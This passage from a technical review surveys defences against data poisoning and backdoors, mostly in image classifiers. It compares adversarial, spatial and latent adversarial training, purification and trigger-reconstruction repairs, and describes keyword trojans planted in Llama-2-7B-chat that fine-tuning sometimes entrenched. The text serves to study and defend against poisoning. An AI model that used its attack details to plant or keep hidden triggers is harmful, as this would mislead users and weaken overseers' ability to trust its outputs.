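Later researchers have mostly dropped poison immunity from their comparisons. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) treats EPIC as the state of the art in detecting clean-label poison and compares only detection methods. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* mentions the work of Geiping and colleagues as one of several empirical defences. It criticises such studies for measuring accuracy without analysing how adversarial training changes a model's sensitivity to its inputs. The tests from 2022 seem to be the latest independent evidence on the method.

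Newer defences have moved towards purification, which alters the training images to remove whatever an attacker may have added. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses generative models to make many small random changes to each image. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) instead encodes each image with a codebook of 512 learned entries and rebuilds it from those, which leaves little room for a fine-grained perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, this reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 44% to 0% at 92.80% accuracy, and that of Bullseye Polytope in fine-tuning from 46% to 0% at 91.43%. Ordinary JPEG compression also reached 0% on both, with accuracy of 90.00% and 90.40%, so a method that takes little computation can stop the standard form of these attacks. These results don't show that purification is the stronger defence, because the undefended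 rates are about half those that Geiping and colleagues faced, and Branch and colleagues report no attack designed to survive the codebook.

EPIC matched poison immunity in 2022 but has performed worse in other groups' tests. Branch and colleagues measured 10% success for gradient matching at 85.14% accuracy, and 42% for Bullseye Polytope in fine-tuning, where EPIC's inventors had reported 0%. Han and colleagues found that, when training from scratch, EPIC discarded about 40% of the training data and caught fewer than 100 of 500 poisons. Gradient matching still succeeded in only 5% to 10% of their trials, perhaps because so few of the poisons matter. On Tiny ImageNet, EPIC left the success rate of Bullseye Polytope unchanged at 30%. Results for filters in general vary greatly between laboratories. With Deep k-NN, which removes images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours,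 gradient matching had a success rate of 75% in the 2022 test with a budget of 16/255 and 10% in Han and colleagues' test.

Han and colleagues' own filter, SAGE, compares each training image with a few that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. With two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two known poisons, it held gradient matching to 5% or less and stopped Bullseye Polytope completely, while discarding under 2% of the data. Coverage of the classes mattered more than the number of verified images. When the clean examples were drawn at random rather than evenly across the classes, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. A defender with two confirmed poisons already knows that an attack is under way, whereas poison-immunity training does not require this knowledge.

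## Does adversarial training weaken backdoors or strengthen them?

Experiments on MNIST have given opposite results on whether adversarial training weakens or strengthens backdoors. A backdoor's success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu found that adversarial training raised this rate from 17.2% to 67.2%. Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), found that it lowered the rate from 100% to zero. One might expect a reduction because the last step of a backdoor attack, adding the trigger to a test image, resembles evasion, and a network trained to ignore small changes to its input might ignore the trigger too.

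Both groups poisoned 5% of the data and let adversarial training change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weng and colleagues pasted a 3 × 3 pixel sticker onto images and kept their correct labels, while Manoj and Blum added a faint X that changed no pixel by more than 0.3 and gave the images a false label. Later work suggests that the form of the trigger accounts for much of the disagreement.

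### Which triggers fit inside the perturbation budget?

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and the trainer allows it to change by at most 8/255. The table compares four triggers on this scale.

| Trigger | Values changed | Largest change | Straight-line distance | Inside the 8/255 ball? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
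| 3 × 3 black patch turned white | 27 | 255/255 | 5.20 | No |
| One black pixel turned white | 3 | 255/255 | 1.73 | No |
| Faint pattern, 8/255 everywhere | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | Yes |
| Another picture blended in at 10% | up to 3,072 | up to 25.5/255 | up to 5.54 | Usually not |

The faint pattern's changes, summed over all values, are more than three times as large as the patch's. The pattern still fits inside the ball because the limit applies to each value separately. The patch exceeds that limit by a factor of almost 32.

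If a trigger fits inside the perturbation ball, a network that classifies an image correctly under every perturbation in the ball will also classify it correctly with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, this applies to only about half of the test images, because adversarially trained networks are not robust on the rest.

The patch, by contrast, stays plainly visible in every perturbed training image, because at 8/255 the trainer can darken a white pixel only from 255 to 247. It is a robust feature in the sense of the earlier Gaussian example.

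### Why a robust network may rely more on a patch

Weng and colleagues attribute their result to the trigger's robustness. A network that has learned to ignore non-robust features depends more on robust ones, including the trigger, which the attacker always pairs with the target class.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on whether the poisons are correctly labelled. A network can classify clean-label poisons without using the trigger, because they really do belong to the target class. By the gradient formula from the last section, the push towards using the trigger is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives the correct class. If an ordinary network gives that class a probability of 99%, and an adversarially trained network gives it only 50% on the perturbed image, the push is fifty times as strong in the second network. When the label is false, the image's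 natural features favour a different class, so even ordinary training pushes the network strongly towards learning the trigger.

The table gives the main results as percentages. The sticker covered 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet.

| Data set and network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarial | Backdoor success, standard | Backdoor success, adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
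| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.1 | 98.8 | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 90.0 | 79.3 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet, pretrained ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 55.5 | 3.9 | 65.4 |

General inaccuracy cannot explain the ImageNet figure, because with 1,000 classes a random error would land on the attacker's class only about one time in a thousand.

The number of classes also limits a clean-label attacker, who can poison only images of the target class. That class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10 but only about 0.1% of ImageNet. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 therefore means altering half of one class. But adversarial training strengthened the attack even with 1% poison, raising its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 15.2% under standard training to 88.9%. The success rate rose even with a single-pixel trigger, from 31.1% to 69.8%.

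Weng and colleagues also tried a trigger that removes the blue from a small region. They call it non-robust because people hardly notice it, yet its success on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%. Removing the blue can change that colour value by far more than 8/255, so the trigger is robust to the perturbations used in adversarial training.

These experiments are better evidence for the effect than for its cause. The paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer preferred a narrower claim, that robust models tend to pick up triggers that are consistent with the class. One reviewer objected that the explanation rested on a single image example. One of the paper's results also fits the proposed trade-off poorly. Adding layers that denoise a network's internal features raised backdoor success on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6%, although robustness to evasion stayed at zero. Evidently, something other than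 robustness can make a network more susceptible to a trigger.

### What happens to other backdoor defences

Adversarial training may also affect other defences used alongside it. Weng and colleagues tested two filters that look for unusual internal activations among images of the target class. Against relabelled stickers and standard training on CIFAR-10, 82% and 100% of the images that the filters removed were poisoned. Against clean-label stickers and adversarial training, the figures were 50% and 48%, about what removing images at random would achieve, since half of the class was poisoned. At lower poisoning rates, the filters again did about as well as chance. The comparison changes both the labels and the training method, so it does not show which change made the filters fail.

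Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from a trained network and then retrains the network to ignore it, did better. It reduced the success of the clean-label sticker on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 99.9% to zero. With a more complex watermark, success fell to 1.2%, compared with 39.3% for a relabelled version of the attack on a network with standard training. A robust network may learn a patch more readily, but the patch may also be easier to reconstruct from it.

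*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) distinguishes between this kind of repair and adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data. A defender who hears that "adversarial training removes backdoors" needs to know which one the speaker means.

### Moving pixels instead of changing their values

If a patch survives because the trainer can barely change its pixel values, the trainer could perturb something else. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, compared the usual norm-bounded perturbations with spatial ones, which shift pixels to new positions. The inner attack then looks for a spatial distortion of the image that raises the loss. The spatial budget limits the size of this distortion, while a pixel budget limits the change in pixel values, so a spatial budget of 0.025 is not comparable with a pixel budget of 8/255.

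They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several triggers. BadNets, the standard patch attack, used a 3 × 3 checkerboard. The Blended attack overlaid a faint Hello Kitty picture on the whole image, and WaNet warped the image smoothly. The 2023 journal version by Gao and colleagues added a faint sinusoidal pattern. The table combines their results.

| Trigger | Success, standard training | Norm-bounded adversarial training | Spatial adversarial training |
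|---|---:|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 100% at 12/255, near zero at 16/255 | 3.03% at 0.025 |
| Blended picture | 98.47% | 4.56% at 4/255 | About 80% |
| Sinusoidal pattern | – | Near zero at 12/255 | Not removed |
| WaNet warp | 95.04% | Largely removed | Largely removed |

Norm-bounded training thus works against the patterns that cover the whole image, and spatial training works against the patch. Spatial training also weakened two other patch attacks. Gao and colleagues conjecture that spatial distortion destroys the patch's pattern. The checkerboard may be an easy case, because shifting it by a fraction of a pixel can average its black and white squares into grey.

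The Blended result shows that adversarial training can stop a trigger that does not fit inside the ball. Mixing in another picture at 10% can change a pixel value by up to 25/255, over six times the budget that removed the backdoor. The attack also relabels its images, so the earlier upper bound on clean risk does not apply. A likely reason the defence still works is that it does not have to erase the pattern, and may only need to disturb it until the image's ordinary features are more reliable cues for the network.

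Adversarial perturbations again weakened backdoors more than random ones did. Random spatial distortions that gave about the same clean accuracy as spatial adversarial training (84%) left BadNets with a 45% success rate. Against Blended, random noise that gave 87% accuracy left a 57% success rate.

In their supplement, Weng and colleagues report a test on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, where the backdoor still succeeded every time. Gao and colleagues are therefore not quite fair when they call these earlier findings incomplete for ignoring the effect of the budget. The two groups used different networks and triggers, and Weng and colleagues poisoned ten times as much of the data (5% instead of 0.5%). These differences may explain why a large budget helped only in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Even where it helps, training with such a large budget greatly reduces accuracy,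 which at 16/255 was about 70% in one experiment and 62.8% in the other.

### Training against both kinds of trigger

Defenders do not know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two perturbations in what they call composite adversarial training. For each batch of images, the method does the following:

1. Find a spatial distortion that raises the loss, and apply it.
2. Find a norm-bounded perturbation of the distorted image that raises the loss further, and add it.
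3. Update the network on the result, keeping the given label.

With budgets of 0.025 and 2/255, Gao and colleagues reduced the average success of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.24% to 2.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, average attack success fell from 97.85% to 5.46% and clean accuracy from 75.89% to 56.18%. The network lost about a quarter of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, compared with about a seventh on CIFAR-10. One attack on CIFAR-100, which blended in a random pattern, still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

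Neural attention distillation repairs a trained network using clean images. On CIFAR-10, it left an average attack success rate of 7.77% but kept accuracy at 88.20%. A defender who has trustworthy clean data might reasonably prefer it, though the composite method has the advantage of not needing such data.

In the journal version, Gao and colleagues report that the method no longer removed the BadNets backdoor completely when 5% or 10% of the data were poisoned, though it still reduced the success rate a good deal. Geiping and colleagues added random patches to their simulated poisoner, which is another way to prepare for patch triggers but does not address faint patterns.

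Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against norm-bounded adversarial training. It applies gradient matching to images of the target class. Its success rate stayed below 3% when the trainer used a budget of 8/255. But the same procedure reached only 48.68% against standard training, even when the attacker could change each pixel value by 16/255. The attack is not a demanding test of adversarial training, because it fails about half the time even without a defence. It also did not target the composite method.

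### Backdoors as a use of spare capacity

Manoj and Blum conclude from theory that a backdoor can exist only if the classifier has spare capacity to memorise inputs that never occur in ordinary data.

A classifier might predict one of two classes from the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. If $x_2$ is zero in all real data, as a corner pixel might always be black, the weights (1, 0) and (1, −5) give identical predictions on every real input, so no test on clean data can distinguish them. If an attacker sets $x_2$ to 1, the second set of weights subtracts 5 from the score, which can change the prediction. Training examples with $x_2=1$ and a false label will push the learner towards the second set.

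For the general definition, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of available classifiers and $h^*$ the one that gives the correct labels. The memorisation capacity is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

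The classifier can therefore give the extra sets any labels and still be right on ordinary data. Manoj and Blum prove that, when the extra sets consist of images with triggers, a backdoor attack of the kind they define is possible if this capacity is at least one and impossible if it is zero. A linear classifier with $d$ features has a capacity of at least $d-s$ when the real data vary in only $s$ directions. In the example above, $d$ is 2 and $s$ is 1.

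The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on how complex the classifiers are and how reliable the backdoor should be. It does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the necessary poisoning rate can be tiny in a large data set. The theorems cover only two classes and assume a learner that fits its training data perfectly, and the capacity of a deep network is hard to compute. But they suggest why adversarial training has such mixed effects. Adversarial training forces the classifier to keep the same label throughout a neighbourhood of each training image, which uses up spare capacity there but not further out, where patched images lie.

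### The training loss as a warning sign

The same theory suggests a test for poison. Suppose the attacker adds a faint trigger to images of a 7 and labels them 0. Clean 7s in the training set are labelled correctly, and adversarial training requires the network to classify them as 7 even after small changes, including adding the trigger. The network cannot do this and also fit the poisoned images. Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough data and an exact solution to the training problem, training will either produce a classifier that resists the backdoor or leave a robust loss high enough to reject the data.

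They tried this on the ten digits of MNIST with a small convolutional network. Robust loss here means the share of images the network misclassifies under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3, estimated from 5,000 training images. The table gives their results for an attacker whose target class is 0.

| Share of training data poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust training loss, standard training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
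| Robust training loss, adversarial training | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Training error without PGD, adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Backdoor success, standard training | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor success, adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

At 5% poison, the robust training loss was 1.00 under standard training and 0.13 under adversarial training. This difference isn't evidence of an effect of poison, because standard training also gives a loss of 1.00 on clean data. The rise from 0.09 to 0.41 along the second row is the warning sign.

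The rise is about as large as one would predict. If the network never predicted the false labels of the poisoned images and did as well on the rest as it would have without poison, its robust losses should be 0.14, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.36. The ordinary training error in the third row shows the effect even more clearly at low poisoning rates, since it starts from a lower level. The share of images that the network does not fit is almost exactly the share that the attacker mislabelled.

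To use the test, a defender has to know what loss to expect from clean data. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because networks can become quite robust on it. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network already misclassifies about 53% of images under attack. By the same calculation, 5% poison would raise the robust loss there only to about 55%, an increase that a change of settings could easily cause. The test should also miss clean-label triggers, because a correctly labelled image with a patch is consistent with the rest of the training set.

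### Newer triggers and architectures

Recent attacks still use both patches and patterns as triggers. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) plants backdoors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When successful triggers were added to many other images, patches worked 95% of the time on average and patterns limited to 16/255 worked 86% of the time. Patterns limited to 8/255 could exceed 90% if training included blurred images. An attacker could therefore get around a defence that covers only one kind of trigger by using the other.

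We can be less confident that these findings hold across architectures. Weng, Gao and their colleagues used convolutional networks, while many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and compute how each relates to the others. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that defences developed for convolutional networks perform much worse on transformers. In *PASTA* (2026), a patch planted at one position in a transformer's training images still worked when the attacker placed it in a neighbouring square, and training with several positions strengthened this effect. Spatial adversarial training might do less against such a trigger if it works by displacing the patch than if it works by distorting the patch's pattern, and the experiments on convolutional networks do not show which is the case.

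Other researchers now use adversarial perturbations to find poisoned images before the final training run. Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), accept that adversarial training works only for certain triggers. They first train a network on the poisoned data and then run PGD on each training image. With six attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, images with triggers usually took more steps to misclassify than clean ones. Once PGD had changed the prediction, the network assigned at least 40% of the poisoned images to their true class, compared with the 11% expected if the new predictions were spread evenly over the nine other classes. Yin and colleagues use the number of steps to pick out suspicious images and the new predictions to relabel them.

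In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) also filter the data first but then train adversarially on what remains. They report that this removes backdoors about as well as more complex methods and produces a network that also resists evasion. Filtering first makes sense given the earlier results, because adversarial training on unfiltered data may strengthen a clean-label patch. However, the defence then depends heavily on the filter, since Weng and colleagues needed very little clean-label poison.

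## What does perturbing a network's internal features add?

A white patch that far exceeds a pixel budget of 8/255 may shift a network's internal features much less. Latent adversarial training perturbs the values in a hidden layer instead of the image. Earlier work had mostly used it to resist evasion with less harm to clean accuracy. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also removes trojans, or backdoors. They started with networks that already contained trojans and repaired them with clean data. Perturbing internal features may not work well for the different problem of training a network from scratch on poisoned data.

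### The objective and one training step

As before, $\phi$ is the part of the network up to the chosen hidden layer, here called the encoder, and $f$ is the classifier that follows it. Latent adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\phi,\,f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f(\phi(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Standard adversarial training has $f(\phi(x+\delta))$ in the same place. One training step runs as follows:

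1. Pass a batch of images through the encoder and store $\phi(x)$.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and use PGD to find the change $\delta$, within the budget, that most increases the loss on each image.
3. Limit the perturbed values to the range of the unperturbed values in the batch, which makes wildly unrealistic values less likely.
4. Compute the loss on $f(\phi(x)+\delta)$ with the given labels, and update both the encoder and the classifier.

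Step 2 takes less computation than ordinary PGD because it needs gradients only through $f$. The later the layer, the greater the saving.

Casper and colleagues perturb the network's hidden values as a substitute for triggers that the defender has not found. No attacker in this setting can change those values directly.

### Choosing the layer and the budget

If the encoder does nothing, latent adversarial training is the same as the standard method. The defender can also perturb layers as late as the last hidden layer, where only a linear classifier follows. Casper and colleagues chose layers by trial. For an image classifier, they perturbed the output of the last convolutional blocks, close to the end of the network. For a text classifier with 24 hidden layers, the third gave the best results. These results don't give an obvious rule for choosing a layer in a new network, and a defender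 who doesn't know the trigger cannot directly test which layer is best for removing it.

The budget is also harder to set than for pixels, which all share one scale. Suppose one hidden value has a standard deviation of 0.1 across a batch and another has one of 5. A change of 0.5 is five standard deviations for the first and a tenth of one for the second. Casper and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying each value's perturbation by that value's standard deviation, with a minimum so that every value could change, but this made no clear difference to their results. When they compared layers, they set the budget to a fixed proportion of the size of each batch's activations.

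With a fixed budget, training could also reduce the loss without making the network any more resistant to triggers. If $f$ begins with a linear layer, the network can multiply all its hidden values by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten. Its predictions stay the same, but a perturbation of a given size has a tenth of its former effect. Scaling the budget with the activations prevents this.

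### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a hidden layer has four values, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $t$. The classifier scores class A as $a$, class B as $b+3t$ and class C as $c$. Ordinary images have $t=0$, and the attacker's patch raises $t$ to 2.

| Image | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $t$ | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean image of A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
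| Same image with the patch | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Clean image of B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the hidden layer, the patch moves the image of A a straight-line distance of 2, while the clean image of B is 5.7 away. A defender with a budget of 2 can therefore allow for the patch's shift without treating ordinary images of B as A. The inner attack is not given the patch, but it will mostly raise $t$, because $t$ has the largest weight. A change of 1.2 in the worst direction is enough to produce the label B.

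Training then has to reduce the weight on $t$. If everything else stays fixed, the network withstands all changes of size 2 towards B once that weight falls from 3 to about 1.4. The patch then gives B a score of at most 2.8, which is less than A's score of 4, so the backdoor no longer works, even though the defender never saw the trigger.

This can fail when there are more classes. Suppose the image of A looks somewhat like C, so $c=3$, and the defender's budget is only 1. A change of 0.7 is enough to produce the label C, while B is still 1.2 away. The inner attack now raises $c$ and barely changes $t$, so the network learns to separate A from C and the backdoor remains. Casper and colleagues used attacks of this kind, which raise the loss in whatever way is easiest, and left attacks aimed at a chosen output to future work.

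The perturbation may also correspond to no possible input. Suppose $a$ responds to fur and $b$ to car bodywork, and no image scores 4 on both. The combination still passes step 3, because each value on its own is within the normal range. A network trained to handle such combinations may lose accuracy on real images for no benefit. Casper and colleagues see an advantage in perturbations that need no matching input, because they can stand in for failures whose trigger is unknown. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

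### Trojans in an ImageNet classifier

Casper and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and planted eight trojans by fine-tuning it on a poisoned version of ImageNet. Four used a 64 × 64 pixel patch as the trigger. The other four used a natural feature already present in some images, so the attacker would not need to alter the image. The trojans produced randomly chosen wrong labels.

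The researchers then fine-tuned the network on clean ImageNet training data for one epoch. They compared latent adversarial training with standard adversarial training and with random perturbations of the hidden layer. They tried several budgets for each method and tested the network at several points during training.

They judged the methods by their best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on images with triggers. A version of the network counts as a best trade-off if no other version does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. For both kinds of trigger, all the best trade-offs came from latent adversarial training. The same was true when they replaced the triggers with 18 kinds of evasion attack that none of the methods had trained on. Standard adversarial training left most versions of the network more vulnerable to these attacks than before the repair.

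These results are good evidence of how the three methods rank in this one test. They are weaker evidence of how safe the repaired network was, because they are changes from the trojaned network, not final success rates like those reported for other backdoor defences. The best trade-offs also depend on accuracy measured with the triggers. A real defender would not have the triggers and would have to choose the budget and stopping point from clean accuracy or guesses about the attack.

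The comparison did not include fine-tuning without perturbation, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the clean data alone. A defender who has a clean copy of the whole ImageNet training set could instead train a new network on it.

### Training that entrenched trojans

In text generation, the results were less favourable. Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, using 25 poisoned examples for each. Each trojan made the model respond to a keyword with a particular nonsense sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples of desirable text without the keywords. With some settings and stopping points, the trojans became more entrenched, and the model gave the nonsense sentences a higher probability than before.

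This happened with latent adversarial training, with adversarial perturbations of the model's input embeddings, and with random perturbations. Since random perturbations had the same effect, searching for the worst case cannot be the whole cause. In tests on two data sets with the same trojans, latent training removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did on one data set and worse on the other.

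The Llama-2 result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning on clean data can only weaken a backdoor. However, Llama-2 is not a classifier with a fixed set of classes, and the paper does not report that the ImageNet trojans became entrenched. A defender who cannot measure the trojan would not notice that fine-tuning had strengthened it.

In another test, on a text classifier, latent training gave most of the balanced trade-offs but not all of the best ones. The classifier had only two classes, and its trojans were eight complete sentences with false labels, each repeated 250 times, so the test is weak evidence about triggers that work on many different inputs.

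### Perturbing towards the attacker's class

A newer method deals with the problem of several classes by searching for a perturbation towards each class in turn. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, perturb the last hidden layer. For each class $k$ they look for the smallest single change $s_k$ that would make the network assign every image in a small clean set to that class:

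$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{where}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\phi(x_i)+s_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for every image } i \text{ and every class } j\ne k$$

Here $w_k$ contains the final layer's weights for class $k$. The formula leaves out the constant that the layer adds to each score. Because only a linear layer follows the perturbation, the problem is convex, and standard software can find its exact minimum. With 2,500 images and ten classes there are 22,500 conditions, but only the hardest image for each competing class matters, so only nine conditions are needed.

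If the network has a backdoor, the change towards the attacker's class should be unusually small. Iwahana and colleagues give two reasons. The more convincing one is that training on a backdoor pulls the boundary of the attacker's class towards the clean images of other classes. The other is that triggers are small, so the changes they cause in the hidden layer must be small too. This does not follow, because networks can amplify small changes to an image, which is why evasion works.

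Their measurements fit the second reason. They standardised the ten sizes on CIFAR-10 by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Across six attacks, the attacker's class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, and the next lowest class never scored below −0.55. On a clean network, the lowest score was −1.48. The method also identified the attacker's class under all six attacks on GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

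The repair then fine-tunes the network on the clean images to give the correct label both with and without the perturbation towards the attacker's class. Unlike latent adversarial training, the repair uses the same perturbation for every image and does not search for a new one at each step.

The table gives average percentages over the six attacks on ResNet-18, and separately the percentage success rate of the BadNets patch. Every repair used clean data equal to 5% of the training set. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* perturbs the input images, while FT-SAM looks for weights that can change slightly with little harm. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images.

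| Repair | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Average success | BadNets success | GTSRB accuracy | Average success | BadNets success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93.73 | 99.71 | 100.00 | 94.23 | 98.95 | 100.00 |
| Last hidden layer | 92.24 | 2.43 | 10.88 | 93.94 | 2.39 | 6.78 |
| *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* | 89.96 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 92.85 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| FT-SAM | 92.86 | 2.02 | 2.78 | 94.57 | 34.09 | 100.00 |
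| Fine-pruning | 93.48 | 19.57 | 100.00 | 94.83 | 65.36 | 100.00 |

Perturbing the hidden layer removed most of each backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Perturbing the images removed more but lowered accuracy by a further one to two points. The main advantage of internal perturbations here is therefore higher clean accuracy, which is also why people used them against evasion. On GTSRB, *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* scores slightly higher than Iwahana and colleagues' method on their own combined measure of accuracy and backdoor removal (98.62% against 98.00%), although they claim a clear lead there. FT-SAM also scores higher than their method on CIFAR-10. They report the best combined score on Tiny ImageNet and better results than all the other repairs with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

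The backdoors most relevant to data poisoning survived the repair best. BadNets and Blended, which require access only to the training data, had the highest remaining success rates on both data sets in the table. The repair reduced the success rates of WaNet and Lira, another of the six, to about half a per cent or less. Those two belong to a setting where the attacker may control the whole training process.

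Iwahana and colleagues prove that a suitable change exists if the hidden layer has at least as many values as there are classes, along with other conditions. ResNet-18 has 512 such values, which is enough for Tiny ImageNet but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A suitable change might still exist for ImageNet, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The method also has trouble when there are too few classes. None of $C$ standardised values can be lower than $-\sqrt{C-1}$, so with five classes or fewer, no class could fall below the −2.0 threshold used to flag a class on CIFAR-10. The method also assumes one attacker class, whereas Casper's ImageNet network contained eight trojans at once. Among ten classes, two scores cannot both be below −2.0, so if there were two attacker classes, the method might miss one or both.

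### Training from scratch on poisoned data

All these repairs rely on clean images with correct labels, an advantage that training from scratch on poisoned data lacks. In the invented example, suppose the training set contains the patched image of A with the false label B. With a budget of 2, latent adversarial training pushes the network to output B everywhere within 2 of the patched image and A everywhere within 2 of the clean image. Each of these regions includes the other image's position.

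The same conflict over faint triggers raises the loss in Manoj and Blum's test for poison, where the pixel distance between the two images is fixed. In a hidden layer, however, the network can resolve the conflict by moving the two images apart. If the encoder learns to raise $t$ to 5 instead of 2, the two neighbourhoods no longer overlap and the network can fit both labels. Latent adversarial training could therefore make a trigger more prominent. Scaling the budget with the activations would not necessarily prevent this, because the encoder can enlarge its response to the trigger without enlarging everything else.

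That argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested it. Researchers do not appear to have published any multiclass experiment in 2025 or 2026 that trained a network from scratch on poisoned data while perturbing its internal features. Such an experiment would also need to include attacks on the hidden layer. Poisons that entangle the features of different classes already harm standard adversarial training, and Iwahana and colleagues cite several backdoor attacks designed to be inconspicuous in a network's internal features.

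## Does adversarial training help when the labels are poisoned?

Label flipping doesn't perturb the inputs, so adversarial training has no perturbation to undo, and the upper bound on clean risk doesn't cover changed labels. Adversarial training may even increase the damage. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) observes that the usual practice is to copy each example's given label to its perturbed version. If that label is false, the network learns it for the example's whole neighbourhood instead of a single point. Yet in experiments with random labelling mistakes, adversarially trained networks learned fewer of the false labels than ordinary networks. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the false labels are scattered or concentrated in one region.

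### A three-class example

Suppose a classifier receives a single number and assigns it to class A, B or C. The training set has examples of A at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, of B at 10 to 14, and of C at 20 to 24. Test inputs of class A are spread evenly between −0.5 and 4.5.

An attacker relabels the example at 2 as C. If ordinary training puts each boundary halfway between neighbouring examples, the classifier labels everything from 1.5 to 2.5 as C, which contains 20% of A's test inputs. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.4 requires the label C from 1.6 to 2.4. This requirement doesn't conflict with any other example, so a flexible classifier can fit all the labels, but only by mislabelling at least 16% of A's test inputs. An ordinary classifier could fit the same labels and mislabel only a small interval around 2.

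With a budget of 1.2, the neighbourhood of the false example runs from 0.8 to 3.2 and overlaps the neighbourhoods of all four remaining examples of A. A classifier that assigns the false label throughout this neighbourhood fails on those four correctly labelled examples. The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk therefore assigns the whole region to A.

The attacker can reverse this by relabelling the examples at 1, 2 and 3. The false labels then outnumber the correct ones, and the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk labels everything between −0.2 and 4.2 as C. The table shows how much of A each classifier labels as C.

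| Examples of A relabelled as C | Ordinary training | Budget 0.4 | Budget 1.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One, at 2 | 20% | at least 16% | 0% |
| Three, at 1, 2 and 3 | 60% | at least 48% | at least 88% |

Larger neighbourhoods thus favour the local majority label. In the last case, class B is unharmed and overall accuracy is still about 71%, but 47% of the predictions of C are wrong.

When there are more than two classes, false labels can also be split among several wrong classes, leaving fewer examples with any one wrong label. If the attacker relabels the examples at 1 and 3 as C but the one at 2 as B, assigning the whole region to A is as good as assigning it to C. Random mistakes are usually split this way. In a ten-class problem where 40% of the labels are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly, each wrong class receives only about 4.4% of a class's examples, while the correct class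 keeps 60%. With two classes, all 40% would have the same wrong label.

### Random mistakes and memorisation

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, studied such mistakes in neural networks. (This is not the Zhu group that published the 2026 comparisons of unlearnable examples.) They first trained a small network on 23 points in a plane, two of them mislabelled. Ordinary training produced a small island of the wrong class around each mislabelled point. Under adversarial training, the islands shrank as the number of PGD steps rose, and disappeared at four steps. Each step was 0.02 long, so an attack needed four to use its full budget of 0.08.

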